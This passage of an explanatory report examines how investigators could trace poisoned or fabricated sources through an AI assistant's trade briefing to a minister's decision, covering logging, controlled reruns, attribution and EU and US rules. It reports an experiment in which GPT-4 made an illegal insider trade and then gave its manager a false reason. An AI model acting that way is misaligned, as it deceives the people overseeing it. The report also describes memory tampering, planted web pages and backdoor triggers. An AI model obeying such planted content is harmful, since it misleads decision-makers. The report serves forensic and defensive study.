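| The official's provisional view, later edits and approvals | Whether the output changed anyone's mind |
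| A list of other decisions that used the output | How far the damage spread |

The ministry should keep copies of the pages rather than links, because the tile producers can delete or rewrite a page after the decision. It should also keep pages that the answer did not cite, since they can still influence the answer. People who can edit the assistant should not be able to edit the record.

An assistant's own explanation of a decision is unreliable evidence of what caused it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. More often than not, the model made the illegal trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it. The survey treats an agent's stated reasons as claims that an auditor should check against other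 records.

A record of every question a trade ministry asks an AI model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and officials may ask fewer frank questions if they expect an auditor to read them. The ministry could keep full records only for decisions above a certain value and restrict who can open them. But it would have to choose which decisions to cover before anything went wrong, because it cannot create most of this evidence afterwards.

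### How rarely such records exist

The survey's test for trading agents is whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. This requires time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between each order and the intention behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies in the survey recorded more than three of these five elements.

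The studies most often saved the agent's reasoning and its dated inputs, which were the easiest records to keep. Only a handful recorded human approvals, linked orders to intentions, used outside records such as broker statements, or reran decisions on identical inputs. As a result, a reviewer could often read an agent's stated reason for buying a share, but could not tell who had approved the purchase or whether the agent would repeat it on the same inputs.

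The survey covers published research and doesn't show what records banks keep. A trading firm may keep far better records than an academic experiment, and rules already require brokers to keep many of them. The survey's classifications are also provisional, because one person made them, often from summaries rather than full papers. Still, if researchers who study these agents seldom save enough to reconstruct a decision, an ordinary ministry probably won't either unless it plans to.

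Missing records make it especially hard to trace a fault forward to the decisions it affected. In the survey's invented example, an agent reads an altered headline about the chip company Nvidia on the first day, stores the belief that the company's outlook is good, and buys shares on the third and fifth days. A loss on the ninth day prompts a review. If the records link each purchase to the stored belief, the reviewer can find both and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. Without those links, the reviewer has to suspect every trade or guess which ones were affected.

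Experiments suggest that such a fault could stay hidden for some time. In *TradeTrap*, which the survey describes, Yan and colleagues tampered with an agent's records of its own position, and the account lost 61% without triggering the usual risk controls. False memories also persisted between sessions. When Na and colleagues attacked teams of trading agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that investigated only losses would have missed many corrupted decisions.

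### Rerunning a decision without one source

With a complete record, the trade ministry can test whether the fabricated study influenced the briefing. It gives the same model version the same question, instructions and pages, except the study, and compares the new answer with the old one.

A single rerun is not enough to show that removing a page changed the answer, because a model may answer differently even if nothing has changed. The survey cites experiments in which Khatchadourian reran financial agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most capable models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Some small models almost always repeated their decisions but were only 20% to 42% accurate. If the ministry's assistant repeats itself 70% of the time, removing a harmless page will appear to change the answer in about three reruns out of ten.

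The ministry therefore needs many reruns with the study and many without. Suppose it does 20 of each, and the assistant recommends the quota in 18 of the runs with the study and 6 of the runs without it. The gap is 60 percentage points. If the study made no difference, the typical gap due to chance would be:

√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/20 + 1/20)) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points

A gap four times that size is strong evidence that the study influenced the recommendation, but not that the study was false. Removing the exporters' genuine customs records might change the answer just as much, so someone still has to check whether the study's authors and data exist.

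The test can also miss a real influence. If the producers planted the same claim on two sites, removing either page leaves the other in place, so neither seems to matter. The ministry would have to remove them together. Ten retrieved pages make 45 possible pairs, and 20 reruns for each would take 900 runs, which is practical for an important decision but not for every briefing. Grouping pages that make the same unusual claim and removing each group at once would take fewer runs.

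The reruns have to use the saved pages. If the assistant searches the web again, it may return a different page in place of the missing one, and the ministry will be testing two changes at once. If the model is hosted, the supplier may also have withdrawn or updated the version the ministry used.

None of this works for a claim the model learned in training, because there is no page to remove. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack detected in use back to the training examples responsible. It requires the training data, which a ministry seldom has. Hershkovitz calls this kind of forensic attribution "immature and costly". The ministry could instead compare versions of the model from before and after the suspected poisoning, although other differences between them would complicate the result.

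### From the briefing to the minister

No one can repeat the minister's decision without the briefing to see whether it would have been different. The closest substitute is a record of what the official and the minister were inclined to do before the briefing arrived. If the official wrote "challenge the duty" on Monday and recommended the quota on Wednesday, after reading only the briefing, the output probably changed the advice.

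A threshold set in advance would be better evidence. Suppose the minister had said in an earlier meeting that the country should go to the World Trade Organization if the duty would cost exporters more than €20 million. The briefing then puts the loss at €10 million, when the true figure is €40 million. The false estimate puts the loss below the minister's threshold when it is actually above it. If the minutes show instead that the minister wanted the quota anyway, the false estimate probably didn't change the decision.

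Interviews after a scandal are less reliable. A minister who regrets the quota has reason to blame the assistant, and an official who forwarded the briefing without reading it has reason to say it made no difference. Internal documents are more reliable, but outsiders may need a court order to get them, as the scholars who sued over the humanities grants did.

The ministry could also test the false estimate's effect on twenty trade officials who had not worked on the dispute. Ten would read the complete file, ten would read it without the estimate, and the ministry would compare their recommendations. This would show how much the estimate sways people like the minister's advisers, but not what this minister would have done without it.

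### Who did it

An investigator who knows that a page is false still may not know who paid for it. The fake trade journals favour the tile producers, but a competitor could have planted them to get the producers into trouble. The neighbouring government also benefits from the duty. The investigator needs evidence that connects a person to the pages, such as registration details, payments, shared accounts or a witness.

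One company may have collected a tampered model's training data, another trained the model, a third adapted it and a fourth hosted it. Anyone involved could have introduced the fault or passed it on unknowingly. A backdoor scanner may recover a trigger, but the trigger does not identify who planted it.

When several AI agents work together, it is difficult to tell which one made a mistake. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a benchmark called Who&When, which contains failed runs by teams of agents. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in 14.2%. These were ordinary failures, and an attacker who tried to shift the blame would presumably make the task harder. Finding the corrupted agent would also not reveal who had corrupted it.

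Insiders are easier to trace if the organisation has prepared for them. The NSA guidance recommends that developers record changes to their data in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, and that whoever makes a change sign it digitally. If an insider deletes 400 articles sympathetic to the exporters, the ledger will show when they were deleted and whose key signed the deletion. Someone else could have stolen the key, but its owner is a much better starting point than a list of everyone with access.

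### What current rules would have preserved

The most relevant legal requirement, a logging duty in the European Union's AI Act, does not apply yet. According to the survey, systems classed as high-risk must log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. The Act's original 2024 text also requires these systems to have measures against data poisoning, where appropriate.

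In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply to the sensitive uses that the Act lists from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

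The listed uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. They do not include algorithmic trading, as noted in the survey, and do not seem to cover an assistant that drafts trade briefings. If the tile ministry were in the EU, the Act would probably not require it to keep a log of the briefing, even after 2030.

If the rules did cover the assistant, a log might show when the official used it and which version was running. It is less certain to contain the question and the retrieved pages. The survey notes that the logging rules do not settle whether prompts, retrieved material and changes to an agent's memory count as records. Six months is also short for a trade dispute, which can easily last more than a year.

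The July regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to keep data and documents that it needs for an investigation, but an order can't recover logs that a company has already deleted. The office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, while the minimum retention period for the logs that might prove it is only six months.

Finance has stricter rules for some records. American brokers must keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a trail that allows an altered record to be restored. These rules would preserve the order that a misled trading agent placed, but they cover the firm's books and not the agent's internal trace, so the false headline behind the order might be lost. American guidance on model risk for banks, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

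NIST's taxonomy provides a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. It does not require anyone to keep anything, so by itself it would have preserved nothing in the tile case. It does describe useful measures, including recording where data came from and publishing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. NIST acknowledges that such defences have limits, and calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

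The NSA guidance would have preserved the most evidence if the assistant's developer had followed it. The developer would have a signed copy of the original data, a permanent list of changes and a record of the data's path through the system, so an investigator could look up when the fake journals entered the training set. The guidance also covers data that a system uses in operation, so a ministry could apply the same methods to the pages its assistant retrieves. But the guidance is voluntary, and CISA's accompanying announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages organisations to review it.

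These measures are better at detecting altered data than false data. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address on the list and replace its content. According to the guidance, an effective attack on some datasets can cost as little as $60. A hash taken when the list was made would reveal the replacement. The tile producers' journals would pass the same check because their false contents never changed.

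The guidance suggests trusting a claim collected from the open web only if many different sites carry it. This would block a claim that appears only in a single fake journal, but it would work less well against producers who can pay for ten. It could also exclude the exporters' own customs figures, which may appear on only one official site.

### Whether any public case covers the whole chain

None of the poisoning cases that NIST or Hershkovitz describes establishes every step from deliberate poisoning to a changed government or company decision. Neither do the best-known recent incidents, though several of them establish some of the steps.

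| Case | Deliberate tampering? | Changed output? | Changed decision? | Who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Yes | Yes | None that relied on its posts | Twitter users |
| Gmail's spam filter, about 2016 | Yes, through millions of emails | Not established | Not established | Unnamed |
| VirusTotal, a malware-checking service | Yes, through altered ransomware samples | Reported misclassification | Not established | Unnamed |
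| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Yes, according to xAI | Yes | None known | Unnamed |
| Notes planted in assistants' memory, 2026 | Yes | Not established | Not established | 31 businesses |
| False video about James Talarico, 2026 | False video, but perhaps not aimed at AI | Yes | None known | Linked to Storm-1516 |

The three older cases, Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, all involved systems that kept learning from what users sent them, so attackers could feed them training data directly. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it usually requires some control over training, but it also warns that an attacker with little money could control part of the public data that models learn from. These claims can both be true because getting material into a dataset is easier than making the finished model behave as the attacker intends.

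A fraud case in NIST's taxonomy comes closer to a government decision. American prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey used wigs and fake driving licences to get past ID.me, a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. This was not poisoning, because he deceived the system while using it and did not change the model. The fraud also left a named claimant, forged documents and payments to trace, but a slanted briefing might leave no such evidence.

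The lack of a complete public case is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would be so hard to prove. Victims may not notice, the records may be gone, and a company or intelligence agency that discovers an attack may keep it secret. Suppose that each successful attack has a 1% chance of becoming a fully documented public case. If there have been 100, the chance that none has become public is:

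0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%

If there have been none, the chance of seeing no case is 100%. The absence of a case therefore favours "none" over "100" by a factor of less than three, which is weak evidence.

The lack of public cases is equally weak evidence that attacks are happening in secret. There would also be no cases if nobody had ever succeeded, and cheaper methods such as lobbying may make the effort unnecessary. The lack of cases does count against very large numbers of successful attacks. If there had been 500, each with the same 1% chance of being publicly proven, the probability of no public case would be about 0.7%. The 1% is a guess, but someone who believes there have been hundreds of successful attacks has to argue that the real chance is far lower.
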